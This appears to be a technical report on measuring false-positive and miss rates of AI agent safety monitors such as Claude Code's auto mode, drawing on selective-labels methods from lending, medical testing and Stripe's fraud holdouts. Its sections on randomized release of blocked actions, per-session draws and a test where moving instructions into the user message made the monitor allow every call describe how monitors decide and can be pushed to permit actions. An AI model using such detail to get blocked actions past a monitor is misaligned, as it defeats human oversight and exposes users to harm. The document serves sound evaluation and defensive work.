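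Gaps in overlap can be very large in lending. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) examined 390,644 LendingClub loan applications from 2012. Of these, 180,903 (46%) had recorded credit scores below the minimum of 660, and none of those applicants received a loan. Any default rate predicted for this group is therefore an extrapolation.

Researchers can rarely check such predictions, but Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lender in Spain that had approved 1,967 applications at random. In that sample, 66% of the loans went bad, compared with 39% of loans approved in the usual way. The researchers used several methods to estimate how many loans would go bad if a new scoring model accepted only the safest 20% to 40% of applicants, then compared the estimates with the random sample.

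| Method | Typical error in the estimated share of bad loans |
|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 3.6 points |
| Reweight accepted applicants | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust estimate | 11.7 points |
| Draw outcomes from earlier risk scores | 1.3 points |

The doubly robust estimate did worse than ignoring the rejected applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting outcomes from 2,409 characteristics and to the changes they had to make to fit the method to credit data. The most accurate method assigned each rejected applicant a random outcome, using probabilities based on an earlier scoring model, and averaged the results over many draws. This suggests that prediction can work when decisions are largely automated, as they were at this lender. But an operator shouldn't use a monitor's own risk scores in the same way to evaluate that monitor. If the monitor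 gives high risk scores to harmless actions it blocks, those scores will make the false-positive rate look low.

Reject inference was less useful for training new scoring models. Only four of the nine corrections tested did better overall than ignoring rejected applicants. The worst one labeled every rejected applicant as bad, which is like assuming that every block was right.

Good results on accepted applicants are also weak evidence that a model works on rejected ones. In one of the paper's simulations, a scoring model appeared to accept 1.4% bad applicants when tested on past acceptances, but the true figure was 21%. Similarly, an outcome model for a monitor could do well on allowed actions the operator held back for testing and still fail on blocked ones.

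*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) reanalyzes a German bank's records. The bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications, and 169 of those borrowers defaulted. The paper concludes that the data do not identify what reject inference is supposed to correct for. A more elaborate model can't supply that information.

### Medical tests verified in only some patients

Medical researchers face a similar problem, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes as closely related to selective labels. Doctors often give a definitive test, such as a biopsy, to only some of the patients they screen, mostly those with abnormal results. The resulting distortion in estimates of the screening test's accuracy is called verification bias. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983 that assumes patients without a biopsy have the disease as often as biopsied patients with the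 same screening result.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through an example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan flagged 25 of the 60 who were healthy, a false-positive rate of 42%. The correction reduces this to 9% because it counts the many healthy patients with normal scans who never had a biopsy. The share of diseased patients the scan detects also falls, from 91% to 57%.

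The second figure depends heavily on a few patients. If the biopsies had found disease in two instead of five of the patients with normal scans, the corrected detection rate would be 77%; with one, it would be 87%. In simulated studies of 5,000 patients, of whom 10% had the definitive test, the 95% confidence intervals for the screening test's overall accuracy contained the true value only 77% of the time.

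A monitor's log is harder to correct because it contains no verified cases among the blocked actions. User overrides can supply a few. If users overrode 20 of the 4,000 blocks, each overridden action that proved harmful instead of benign would lower the estimated share of wrong blocks by five percentage points, or 200 actions. Users also choose which blocks to override, so the overridden actions may not resemble the others.

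### When experts agree, and when they agree wrongly

If no similar action ever ran, an operator could fill in outcomes where experts agree, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes. The method finds those cases with a model that predicts the experts' decisions, and uses recorded outcomes for the rest.

A test of this method used data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The county learns whether investigating a report would lead to the child's removal from home only if it investigates. The method filled in "no removal" where the predicted chance of an investigation was below 5%. This made little difference to measured accuracy on the real data, because workers were seldom that consistent about closing a case without investigating. In a partly artificial version of the data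 with more consistent decisions, a model trained only on investigated cases did badly on cases that workers had confidently and correctly closed. Testing the model only on investigated cases didn't reveal this problem.

Usually only one worker judges each case, so researchers have to infer whether workers would agree. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) estimate how much each worker's past decisions influence a prediction. They count a confident prediction as agreement only if it rests on the decisions of many workers. They warn that workers may also agree because they share a false belief or a bias, and that the recorded data alone can't rule this out.

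Suppose engineers who approve commands by hand have always refused pushes to a repository with an unfamiliar name, because they don't know that their company bought the repository's owner last year. The monitor also blocks these pushes, which make up 600 of the 2,400 pushes it blocked. Labeling all 600 as harmful removes 540 of the predicted wrong blocks and lowers the estimated false-positive rate from 0.32% to 0.27%. No push to that repository ever runs, so nobody sees evidence that the label is wrong. The operator should ask the engineers why they refuse an action and check the reason against other records, such as a list of the company's repositories.

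### Limiting how much blocked actions may differ

An operator who doubts that blocked and allowed actions are equally harmful can state how much they might differ and report the resulting range. Rambachan and colleagues develop this approach for cases with selective labels. One of their options limits the unknown rate to multiples of the observed one:

*L* × predicted harmful rate ≤ true harmful rate among blocked actions ≤ *U* × predicted harmful rate.

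Setting both *L* and *U* to 1 assumes no unobserved confounding. Removing the limits gives the worst-case bounds again.

In the example, the model predicts that 20% of the blocked actions were harmful and 80% were benign. Suppose the operator accepts that blocked actions might be anywhere from a quarter as likely to twice as likely to be harmful as similar allowed ones. Then between 5% and 40% of the blocked actions were harmful, and between 60% and 95% were benign.

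| Harm among blocked actions, compared with similar allowed ones | Wrong-block share | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 80% | 0.32% |
| The same to twice as common | 60% to 80% | 0.24% to 0.32% |
| A quarter as common to twice as common | 60% to 95% | 0.24% to 0.38% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 0% to 0.40% |

These ranges don't include sampling error. The second row is reasonable if the monitor is at least somewhat good at telling dangerous pushes from safe ones, because the pushes it blocks should then be more dangerous than those it allows. The third row also covers a monitor that makes a systematic mistake, such as blocking every push to the company's own repository, where pushes are safer than average.

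It can be easier to judge how large a difference would overturn a conclusion. If an operator reports a false-positive rate below 0.35%, the claim holds unless blocked actions are less than 0.63 times as likely to be harmful as similar allowed ones. Rambachan and colleagues call this threshold a breakdown value. They studied 372,346 loan applications to an Australian bank and found that a credit score made larger errors for applicants with lower incomes. That conclusion could be wrong only if applicants without a loan were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

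Setting too narrow a limit on how much hidden and visible cases can differ gives false confidence. Mansouri took loans with known outcomes and hid more than half of the outcomes, so that the odds of default differed by up to a factor of 3 between hidden and visible cases. Mansouri then estimated a range for the average of each prediction model's largest errors. Before any allowance for sampling error, ranges that assumed a factor below 2 never contained the true value. Ranges that assumed the correct factor of 3 contained it in 11 to 14 of 20 trials, and in 19 or 20 after an allowance for estimation error.

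An operator can run a similar check with two versions of a monitor. In the earlier comparison, a stricter version would have blocked 30 more actions, of which 12 (40%) were harmful. The operator can fit the outcome model without those 30 actions, then use it to predict their harm rate. If it predicts 20%, the true rate is twice that, so *U* should be at least 2. *U* should probably be higher for actions that both versions block, since those are likely to look even more dangerous.

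### Retraining on what the monitor allowed

Using only recorded outcomes does more damage when an operator also retrains the monitor on them. If the monitor wrongly blocks pushes to the company's own repository, the new training data contain no examples of harmless pushes there, so the retrained monitor can make the same mistake with more confidence.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) studies repeated retraining of this kind. Performative prediction is the study of models that change the population they make predictions about, as a monitor does when agents respond to its blocks. The paper proves that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model as far from the right one as the allowed settings permit, even if the population never reacts.

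The proof uses an example in which every applicant would repay a loan. The lender's model has a single adjustable number, and raising it improves the scores of one type of applicant and lowers those of the other. The lender starts by accepting only the first type, who make up 10% of applicants. They all repay, so retraining raises the number to its maximum, and the lender becomes more certain about refusing the other 90%. Trained on everyone's outcomes, the model would have learned to treat both types alike. Real models are more flexible, but they also have to extrapolate to cases missing from their training data.

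Valdrighi and colleagues also simulated 400 rounds of lending and retraining. Adding data from earlier rounds made almost no difference. A doubly robust method diverged, possibly because the lender's fixed threshold violated its assumptions. Reject inference may not solve the problem either. According to *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Scarone and Baeza-Yates (2026) found that using reject inference in a retraining cycle can raise a model's accuracy while the share of bad cases the model catches falls sharply.

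Valdrighi and colleagues propose setting limits on each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and training the model against the worst case within those limits. In the simulation, this method came closest to a model trained on everyone's outcomes. The limits depend on how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. With a fixed threshold, this rate can't be determined from accepted cases alone. In the main experiments, the researchers assumed that the lender knew it, and in a further test they estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

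## Releasing a random sample of blocked actions

A randomized holdout lets a randomly chosen sample of would-be blocked actions run, so the operator can observe their outcomes instead of predicting them from assumptions that the log can't confirm. The operator sets and records each action's chance of running, called its release probability. A holdout keeps most of the monitor's protection in place, unlike a shadow deployment, which lets every flagged action run. The operator can also observe effects on colleagues and outside services that an isolated copy can't reproduce. However, some released actions will do harm.

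### How Stripe measured the payments it blocked

Stripe processes card payments for online businesses and uses a model to score each payment for fraud risk. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* (Manapat, 2018) explains why the company could no longer evaluate the model once Stripe started blocking payments. When a thief uses a stolen card, the cardholder eventually disputes the charge, and the dispute labels the payment as fraud. If Stripe blocks the payment, there is no charge to dispute, so Stripe can't tell whether it stopped a thief or turned away an honest customer.

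Blocking also makes retrained models worse. In Manapat's illustration, a company trains a model on payments from January to September 2013 and tests it on October's, which leaves two months for disputes to arrive. It then blocks every payment that scores above 50. A year later it trains a new model the same way, and that model does much worse. The first model had blocked fraud all year, so the new training data contained much less of it. Criminals also change their tactics, but Manapat says this doesn't explain such a large drop. Senthil Nathan, in *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another account of Stripe's system, warns that models trained on data that lacks some kinds of fraud "forget" how to detect them.

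The first remedy Manapat describes is to give each payment that scores above 50 a 5% chance of going through. The talk uses a hypothetical month of a million payments as an example.

| Score | Payments | Allowed to run | Legitimate | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 |
| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |

Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. Recall is the share of all fraud that the model flags. Each released payment represents 20 flagged ones, so the 4,000 frauds represent about 80,000. Another 10,000 frauds scored below 50, which brings the total to about 90,000. Recall is therefore about 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89%.

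The wrong-block share is therefore 20% and the miss rate is 11%. The false-positive rate is 2.2%, because the 1,000 legitimate payments in the sample represent 20,000 that the model flagged, out of about 910,000 legitimate payments in all. To get these estimates, the company knowingly lets 4,000 fraudulent payments through.

Releasing 5% of blocked payments at every score is wasteful, because a payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud. Manapat imagines a risk team that lets the engineers lose $10,000 a month to fraud they deliberately allow. Spending that budget near a score of 50, where the model is least certain, yields more information. It is therefore better to lower the release probability as the score rises, releasing many payments at 51 and perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at 100.

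Each payment that runs then counts as one divided by its release probability. For example, suppose two payments that ran had scored above 50. One was legitimate and had a release probability of 25%, so it counts as four payments. The other was fraudulent and had a release probability of 20%, so it counts as five. Precision is then five out of nine, or 56%. Raising the threshold from 50 to 62 would stop the legitimate payment from being flagged and increase precision to 100%. The company can calculate this without running the new threshold live, and can test any number of new models on the same records.

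Stripe's estimates of precision and recall over the most recent 90 days were unstable. A payment released with a probability of one in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments, so the estimates moved sharply when such a payment entered the 90-day window and again when it left.

### Inverse probability weighting

Counting each released case as one divided by its release probability is called inverse probability weighting. To see why it works, take one benign action that the monitor would block, with release probability π. It runs with probability π and then counts as 1/π. Otherwise it counts as zero. Its average contribution is π × 1/π = 1, so on average it counts exactly once. Adding up all the blocked actions gives

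estimated wrong blocks = Σ 1/π*ᵢ*, summed over the released actions that proved benign.

Weighting each released action by the inverse of its release probability gives what survey statisticians call the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It doesn't rely on recorded features to make the released actions comparable to those that stayed blocked, because the released actions were chosen at random. Every action it covers must have had a release probability above zero.

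The variance follows from the same two cases. The average of the squared contribution is π × (1/π)² = 1/π, and subtracting the square of the mean leaves 1/π − 1. If the operator draws each action independently, the variances add up:

Var(estimated wrong blocks) = Σ (1/π*ᵢ* − 1), summed over all benign blocked actions.

A benign action with a release probability of 10% adds 9 to the variance. At 2% it adds 49, and at one in 10,000 it adds 9,999, as much as 1,111 actions at 10%. Such low probabilities made Stripe's figures unstable. The operator doesn't know which of the unreleased actions were benign, but can estimate the total variance by weighting the contribution of each released benign action by 1/π*ᵢ*: Σ (1/π*ᵢ*)(1/π*ᵢ* − 1).

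*Counterfactual Estimation and Optimization of Click Metrics for Search Engines* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2014) uses this method to test spelling corrections in a commercial search engine, and recommends a minimum release probability. If the system can't guarantee one, the analyst can replace any smaller probability in the formula with the minimum, which adds a little bias but can drastically reduce the variance.

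It is better to release a given kind of blocked action either often enough to measure how many of its blocks were wrong, or never. Rare releases get large weights, which can distort the estimate. In a log of 4,000 blocks, one benign release with a weight of 10,000 would give an estimate of at least 10,000 wrong blocks. Worst-case bounds still apply to kinds of action that the operator never releases.

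### A monitor that blocks 4,000 of a million actions

Suppose a monitor reviews 1,000,000 actions and would block 4,000 of them. The operator sorts those 4,000 into three groups by how much damage they could do, releases 10% of the low-risk group and 2% of the medium-risk group, and never releases any of the high-risk group.

| Group | Would-be blocks | Released | Benign | Harmful | Estimated wrong blocks |
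|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 3,000 | 300 | 270 | 30 | 2,700 |
| Medium risk | 900 | 18 | 9 | 9 | 450 |
| Severe | 100 | 0 | unknown | unknown | 0 to 100 |

Each low-risk release represents 10 blocks and each medium-risk release represents 50. The estimate is 2,700 + 450 = 3,150 wrong blocks if every severe block was right, and 3,250 if every one was wrong. Assuming for now that all 996,000 allowed actions were benign, the false-positive rate is between 0.315% and 0.325%, before sampling error. From the log alone, the rate could have been anywhere from 0% to 0.40%. Releasing the sample narrowed that range but let 39 harmful actions run.

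Ignoring the weights would overstate the share of blocks that were wrong. Of the 318 released actions, 279 (88%) were benign, but the weighted estimate for all blocks is only 79% to 81%, because low-risk actions make up a larger share of the releases than of the blocks.

For the margin of error, assume that the operator released exactly 300 and 18 actions, chosen at random within each group, and that every block came from a different session. For a group with *N* blocks and *n* releases, of which a share *p* were benign,

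variance = *N*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*.

This gives a variance of 2,430 for the low-risk group and 11,025 for the medium-risk group. The square root of their sum is 116, so the 95% margin is about 230 wrong blocks. Including the unknown severe blocks, the count lies between about 2,920 and 3,480, and the false-positive rate between 0.29% and 0.35%. More than four-fifths of the variance comes from the medium-risk group, where only 18 actions ran.

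If the operator had drawn each action independently and used the simple weighted sum, the margin would have been about 420. Independent draws might release 280 low-risk actions or 320, and the sum varies with that number. Dividing by the number of actions that ran, as in 270/300 × 3,000, removes most of this extra error.

Mistakes in the recorded probabilities can distort the estimate more than chance does. If the software released medium-risk actions at 1% while recording 2%, the weighted sum would count only half of that group's wrong blocks. Li and colleagues found that checking the probabilities was one of the most critical steps and sometimes a difficult one. One of their tests compares the number of releases with the number expected. If the draws are independent, the monitor in the example should release 318 actions, give or take about 34, so a log with 400 releases would suggest a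 fault.

Another test is to assign each released action a value of 1/π and each action that stayed blocked a value of 1/(1 − π). The average over all eligible actions should be close to 2. Storing the random seed for each draw also lets an auditor repeat it.

An operator should publish the results for each group as well as the overall rate. The overall rate can be calculated once the operator has defined the traffic, but it hides differences between groups. In the example, nine in ten low-risk blocks were wrong, compared with half of the medium-risk ones, and an operator could use that difference to decide which rule to loosen first. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026), which describes a gate that checks agents' commands, goes further and argues that the gate's false-positive rate "does not exist as one number".

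### Spending a harm budget

The 10% and 2% in the example were arbitrary. An operator can choose better values by deciding how much harm the release may cause and then minimizing the margin of error within that limit.

Let *N* be the number of blocks in a group, *S* the standard deviation of the outcome, *n* the number of releases, and *c* the expected harm per release. For a benign-or-harmful outcome, *S* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)). One more release in a group reduces the variance by about *N*²*S*²/*n*² and costs *c*. If the reduction per unit of harm is larger in one group than in another, moving some of the budget there will improve the estimate. At the best allocation, *N*²*S*²/(*n*²*c*) is therefore the same in every group, which means that

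*n* is proportional to *N* × *S* / √*c*.

Survey designers use the same rule with money in place of harm, as in the lecture notes *Optimum Allocation* (2025). SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure* documents software that calculates the allocation.

Suppose first that every harmful action does one unit of damage. A low-risk release then does 0.1 units of damage on average, and a medium-risk release does 0.5. *S* is 0.3 for the low-risk group and 0.5 for the medium-risk group. The rule gives about 4.5 low-risk releases for every medium-risk one.

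| Plan | Low-risk releases | Medium-risk releases | Expected harmful actions | 95% margin (wrong blocks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 2% | 300 | 18 | 39 | ±230 |
| Best allocation | 184 | 41 | 39 | ±180 |

The best allocation reduces the margin by about a fifth with no more expected harm and 93 fewer releases. But it releases more medium-risk actions, and if a harmful one did about 14 times as much damage as a harmful low-risk action, the original plan would be best. An operator therefore needs to estimate that ratio before choosing the release rates.

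The operator has to guess *p* and *c* before releasing anything, and can base the guesses on reviewers' labels. Bad guesses make the margin wider than necessary or cause more harm than the operator planned, but they don't bias the estimate, because the weights depend only on the release probabilities.

The formula assigns some releases to every group, however severe. Because it averages harm, it can allow a small chance of destroying a production database if that makes the estimate precise enough. An operator should therefore exclude actions that could do such damage before applying the formula. In the example, excluding all 100 severe blocks adds only 0.01 percentage points of uncertainty.

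### Safety rules

Payment companies can limit each loss because they know the amount of a payment in advance, which operators of agents often can't do. According to Adyen's *Control traffic*, the payments company settles a very small random share of transactions whatever their risk assessment. It still excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments it has refused several times in a row, and payments from high-risk countries. A merchant that sells expensive furniture therefore learns little from this sample about wrong refusals of its largest orders.

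A monitor's operator needs stricter rules:

1. List the categories that will never be released, and remove those actions before the draw.
2. Have a person read each drawn action before it runs, along with the results of a trial in an isolated copy where one is possible. The reader can veto the release.
3. Give the action only the access it needs, such as a key that works for one repository.
4. Prepare a way to reverse it. Copy anything the command could delete or overwrite, and keep the copy for as long as harm might take to appear.
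5. Write down in advance what will end the release.

Anthropic's default block rules are a good starting point for the first list. One group covers irreversible loss, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending internal data outside the company. Another covers actions that weaken security, such as turning off logging. Releasing an action from this second group could also hide the harm done by later actions.

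The exclusion list has to be short, because sampling can't measure false positives among the excluded blocks. If the list covered half of the 4,000 blocks, the false-positive rate would have a range of 0.2 percentage points, however large the sample. The excluded group can also contain simple mistakes. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* reports a case in which the gate treated writing a new file as a destructive command because the file's text contained a dangerous pattern. An operator who never releases commands classed as destructive would not learn from the sample that this one was harmless. Reading all 100 severe blocks should expose such errors, and would take one reviewer about five hours at three minutes each.

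When reviewers veto a release, the sample can't show whether that block was wrong. If they veto 3 of the 18 medium-risk draws, each of which stands for 50 blocks, up to 150 wrong blocks could go uncounted. Adyen avoids this problem by keeping its random sample out of manual review. Skipping review is reasonable for small payments but too risky for commands that could damage a shared system.

Careful review also limits how much operators can learn from releasing blocked actions. They learn little from running an action that everyone already considers safe, and reviewers won't release the ones that look dangerous. The most useful actions to release are those that reviewers can't judge but that would do little damage even in the worst plausible case. For example, a push to a company repository might trigger an automatic build that reviewers can't see from the log. The operator can allow the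 push and cancel the build if it causes trouble.

The reviewer has to answer while the agent waits, so an operator may be able to release blocked actions only when reviewers are on duty. The estimate then applies only to those hours. If unattended overnight jobs behave differently, the false-positive rate for their blocks needs separate bounds.

For the fifth rule, an operator who expects 39 harmful actions could stop the run at 50, which chance alone would seldom produce, or after any single action that does more than a set amount of damage. If harm ends the run, the estimated share of blocked actions that are harmful will be slightly too high, because the run always ends just after a harmful one. The operator should report that the run stopped early.

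Releasing blocked actions at random may harm people who don't benefit from the estimate. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) note in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* that random approval may be unethical in lending, hiring and medical screening. A borrower approved at random may default and end up with worse credit. When a monitor lets a dangerous command through, the user loses a protection they were relying on, and the command may harm a colleague who never agreed to take part. The operator should ask users for permission and release only actions that affect those users' own resources.

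Sometimes a holdout isn't possible. In *Virtual Control Group*, Tocker (2022), writing from Meta, explains that letting suspicious payments through is costly and that product or regulatory constraints often rule it out. Tocker instead uses similar payments that went through to predict what share of the blocked payments were fraudulent. In a test on card payments with known outcomes, the best version of this method had a typical error of 3.8 percentage points. The test's blocking rule used only a few recorded characteristics, so the error may be larger for a monitor that reads whole sessions.

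### One draw per session

A separate draw for every block would give a persistent agent too many chances. If each block has a 5% chance of release and an agent makes 20 blocked attempts in one session, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%.

Twenty is a realistic number because Claude Code's auto mode stops and asks the user after a total of twenty blocked actions. Manapat points out that attempts at payment fraud are also not independent, since a thief may try one card ten times in a row, and recommends allowing or blocking the whole payment session.

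Allowing every action in an agent's session could multiply the damage. It is safer to draw one random number between 0 and 1 at the start of each session and let only the session's first block qualify for release. If the number is below the blocked action's release probability, the action runs, and the monitor blocks as usual from then on. For example, if the number is 0.05, a low-risk action with a 10% release probability would run, but a medium-risk action with a 2% release probability would not. Retrying can't help the agent, since later blocks don't qualify. The agent must not be able to see or predict the number.

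This rule also keeps the estimate easy to interpret. Sessions with and without a release have the same kind of history up to the first block, so the first blocked actions that are released are representative of those that stay blocked.

The resulting rate covers only the first block in each session. If 1,000 of the 4,000 blocks in the example came later in a session, the operator would have to count retries with the first attempt and put worst-case bounds on the rest. A second study could measure later blocks by randomly choosing, before each session starts, whether its first or second block will be eligible for release.

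Sampling by session requires a lot of traffic. If 10% of an operator's sessions included a blocked action, as at Gusto, and the operator released the first one in a tenth of those sessions, 1% of all sessions would contain a release. The operator would then need about 30,000 sessions to get 300 releases.

### Auditing the actions that the monitor allowed

The example assumed that all 996,000 allowed actions were benign. Stripe can check this kind of assumption because cardholders report fraud that its model missed. An agent's harmful action may go unreported, so the operator should also have people examine a random sample of allowed actions.

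If reviewers examine 2,000 allowed actions and find 2 harmful ones, then probably about 1,000 of the 996,000 allowed actions are harmful, which barely changes the false-positive rate.

The miss rate depends much more on the audit. The release implies that between 750 and 850 of the blocked actions were harmful. With 1,000 misses, the monitor would have missed 54% to 57% of all harmful actions. But the audit's 2 cases in 2,000 are consistent with about 120 to 3,600 misses, so the miss rate could be from 12% to 83%, even without counting sampling error in the release.

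A larger audit would help, and so would sampling more heavily where misses are likely. In Anthropic's test on 52 real overeager actions, the fast first filter missed 6.6%, while the full two-stage monitor missed 17%. The filter had flagged more than half of the actions the full monitor missed, but the slower check then cleared them. Actions that are flagged and then cleared make up only about 8% of reviewed traffic. An operator could take half of the audit sample from this group and half from everything else, then weight each action by one divided by its chance of selection.

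Auditing only suspicious cases can find errors but can't measure their rate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guardrail for AI agents that records where a shadow policy disagrees with the active one, as leads for investigation. According to the paper, estimating false positives requires known labels or independently judged samples.

### How long to keep releasing

Lenders have accepted applicants at random for the same reason. In the Spanish data that Kozodoi and colleagues used, the lender accepted 3.3% of applications at random, and about 530 more of those loans went bad than would have at the rate for its ordinary loans.

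Another lender kept each possible loss small. In *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022), a digital lender in Nigeria automatically approved 4% of new applicants regardless of their credit scores. It capped each person's first loan at a randomly chosen amount between about $2.75 and $35.75. The closest equivalent for an agent is to restrict what a released action can reach.

Random acceptance can also correct a model that keeps retraining on its own approvals. Chien and colleagues simulated a lender that accepted no applicants at random, and it never approved anyone in a group that made up 15% of applicants. Its model ranked a good borrower above a bad one 81% of the time on the lender's own records, but only 66% of the time on a representative sample (chance is 50%).

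In learning theory, this problem is called apple tasting, because a taster learns whether an apple is good only by biting it. *Apple Tasting* (2023) models it as a repeated game in which a learner sees a case, predicts 0 or 1, and finds out the right answer only after predicting 1. The learner succeeds if its error rate approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner also chooses which case to judge next.

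*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any set of rules learnable in the easiest standard setting, where the learner sees every answer, can also be learned without random choices when the learner sees answers only for the actions it releases. An operator who wants to estimate an error rate still needs randomness, because releasing actions by a fixed rule provides no release probabilities to use as weights.

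How long an operator should keep releasing blocked actions depends on how much it values future decisions. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* considers a decision maker who faces a stream of similar cases and doesn't know how many would turn out well. If later results count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is lenient at first, becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate, and permanently stops accepting cases once the evidence is bad enough. If only the long-run average matters, the best policy always keeps some chance of accepting a case.

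Both results assume that the share of good cases never changes. Updates change agents and monitors, so even an accurate estimate becomes less useful over time. An operator could repeat the holdout after each major update. If each holdout let 39 harmful actions run, six a year would let about 234 run. Releasing half as many blocked actions each time would halve that number and widen the margin of error by about 40%, from 230 wrong blocks to roughly 330. The estimate would still be precise enough to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.32% from one of 0.2%.

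## Checking a published false-positive rate

Most users of a monitor cannot run their own holdout, so they have to rely on a rate its developer published. Five questions help them judge that rate.

1. Which actions are in the denominator?
2. Who decided that those actions were benign, and how?
3. Was the monitor blocking actions at the time?
4. How many wrong blocks lie behind the rate, and how many sessions did they come from?
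5. Does the traffic resemble the reader's own?

### Anthropic's 0.4%

In March 2026, Anthropic reported a test of auto mode on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' sessions. The fast filter alone had a false-positive rate of 8.5%. Adding the slower check reduced it to 0.4%, or about 40 calls.

Anthropic doesn't say who decided which calls were benign. If someone read the blocked calls and counted only the mistaken blocks, 0.4% is an estimate of the false-positive rate. If Anthropic treated all 10,000 calls as benign because they came from ordinary work, 0.4% is only the block rate, and the false-positive rate could be anywhere from zero to 0.4%.

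The denominator is also unclear, because most tool calls never reach the classifier. The 10,000 calls in the sample were probably mostly ones the classifier reviewed. If they were instead a sample of all calls, and only 2,500 went to the classifier, the monitor would have wrongly blocked 1.6% of the calls it reviewed, and the fast filter would have wrongly flagged about a third of them. A third seems high even for a filter told to err on the side of blocking.

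Anthropic also doesn't say whether these employees had auto mode on. If they didn't, the test resembles a shadow run and leaves out how agents respond to denials.

Sampling error matters less here. If the 40 blocks are independent, the 95% interval for the 0.4% rate is about 0.3% to 0.5%, and the interval for the filter's 8.5% rate is 8.0% to 9.1%. Both would be wider if several blocks came from the same session, but Anthropic doesn't give the number of sessions.

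The miss rate is much less certain. Auto mode missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or only about 9, and the confidence interval runs from 8% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% miss rate can't be a simple count, because 3 misses out of 52 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The 52 actions were all ones that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the monitor may miss a larger share of those.

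At these two rates, about 83% of auto mode's blocks would be wrong if 0.1% of reviewed actions were harmful, and about 32% would be if 1% were harmful.

Other companies may see more wrong blocks than Anthropic did. By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the user is working in, and a company has to list its other repositories and servers. Anthropic doesn't say which settings it used in the test.

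### Other tests of auto mode

Three groups of outside researchers have also measured how often auto mode blocks actions it should allow. Ji and colleagues used ambiguous tasks, and Wu and colleagues used safe counterparts of dangerous tasks. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks such as paying rent and booking travel.

| Test | Cases that the monitor should allow | Source of the labels | Share blocked |
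|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employees' tool calls (10,000 in the sample) | Not stated | 0.4% |
| Sharma and colleagues | 316 calls that the tasks permit | The benchmark's own solutions | 1.3% to 2.5% |
| Wu and colleagues | 102 tasks that use a harmless tool | The design of the tasks | 3.9% |
| Ji and colleagues | The benign actions among 160 reviewed | The benchmark's answer key | 31.9% |

The false-positive rate for the safe twins is per task, not per action. Auto mode blocked 4 of the 102 tasks, so the confidence interval is about 1% to 10%. The classifier also ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead of a Claude model, so this result doesn't describe the monitor that Anthropic's customers use.

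The choice of denominator can also affect a miss rate. In Ji and colleagues' tasks, auto mode missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that its classifier reviewed, but 81.0% of all dangerous actions. The rates differ because edits to files inside the project skip the classifier, and these made up 93 of the 253 actions that changed something. The researchers attribute the gap between their results and Anthropic's to the different workload.

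Sharma and colleagues wanted to test each defense on a fixed list of calls, including calls that an agent might never make. Auto mode isn't available separately from Claude Code, so they had to instruct Claude Code's agent to propose each call. The agent issued only 3,150 of the 3,551 calls on the list, so the other 401 (11%) never reached the classifier.

These missing calls make the refusal rate less certain. In its three runs, auto mode refused between 4 and 8 of the 316 permitted calls. If 11% of all permitted calls were missing, there would be about 40 more on top of the 316. With 8 known refusals, the true refusal rate could then range from 2.2%, if auto mode would have allowed all 40, to 13.5%, if it would have refused them all.

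The calls that remained may also have been easier to judge. Four other defenses, using the same model to make decisions, each refused a smaller share of these 316 calls than of the full set of 1,432. However, the full set repeats some calls at different points in a task, which could explain part of the difference.

In live use, calls that the tested agent left out don't belong in the false-positive rate. But they matter when someone applies the rate to a different agent, because that agent might propose them.

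The placement of the instruction mattered even more. The researchers put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives before the user's first message. When they moved it to the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. The classifier treats the user's messages as evidence of permission, so a test in which the user explicitly requests every action can make a monitor's false-positive rate look like zero.

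### OpenAI's two approval rates

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review approves 99.1% of requests to act outside the sandbox, and that 99.93% of all actions go ahead. Its denial rate is therefore 0.9% of those requests, or 0.07% of all actions. In the earlier snapshot of 10,000 actions, the monitor denied 7 of the 720 it reviewed (0.97%). Only 3 of those denials, or 0.03% of all actions, ended with the agent stopping to ask the user.

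A developer who wants to know how often the monitor will block an action needs a rate based on all actions, while someone judging the monitor's decisions needs the rate for reviewed actions. The rate for reviewed actions also depends on which actions the sandbox allows without review. Suppose half of the 720 requests were routine network calls that the monitor always approved. If OpenAI changed the sandbox to allow those calls without review, the denial rate would rise from 0.97% to 1.9%, although the monitor would still deny the same 7 actions.

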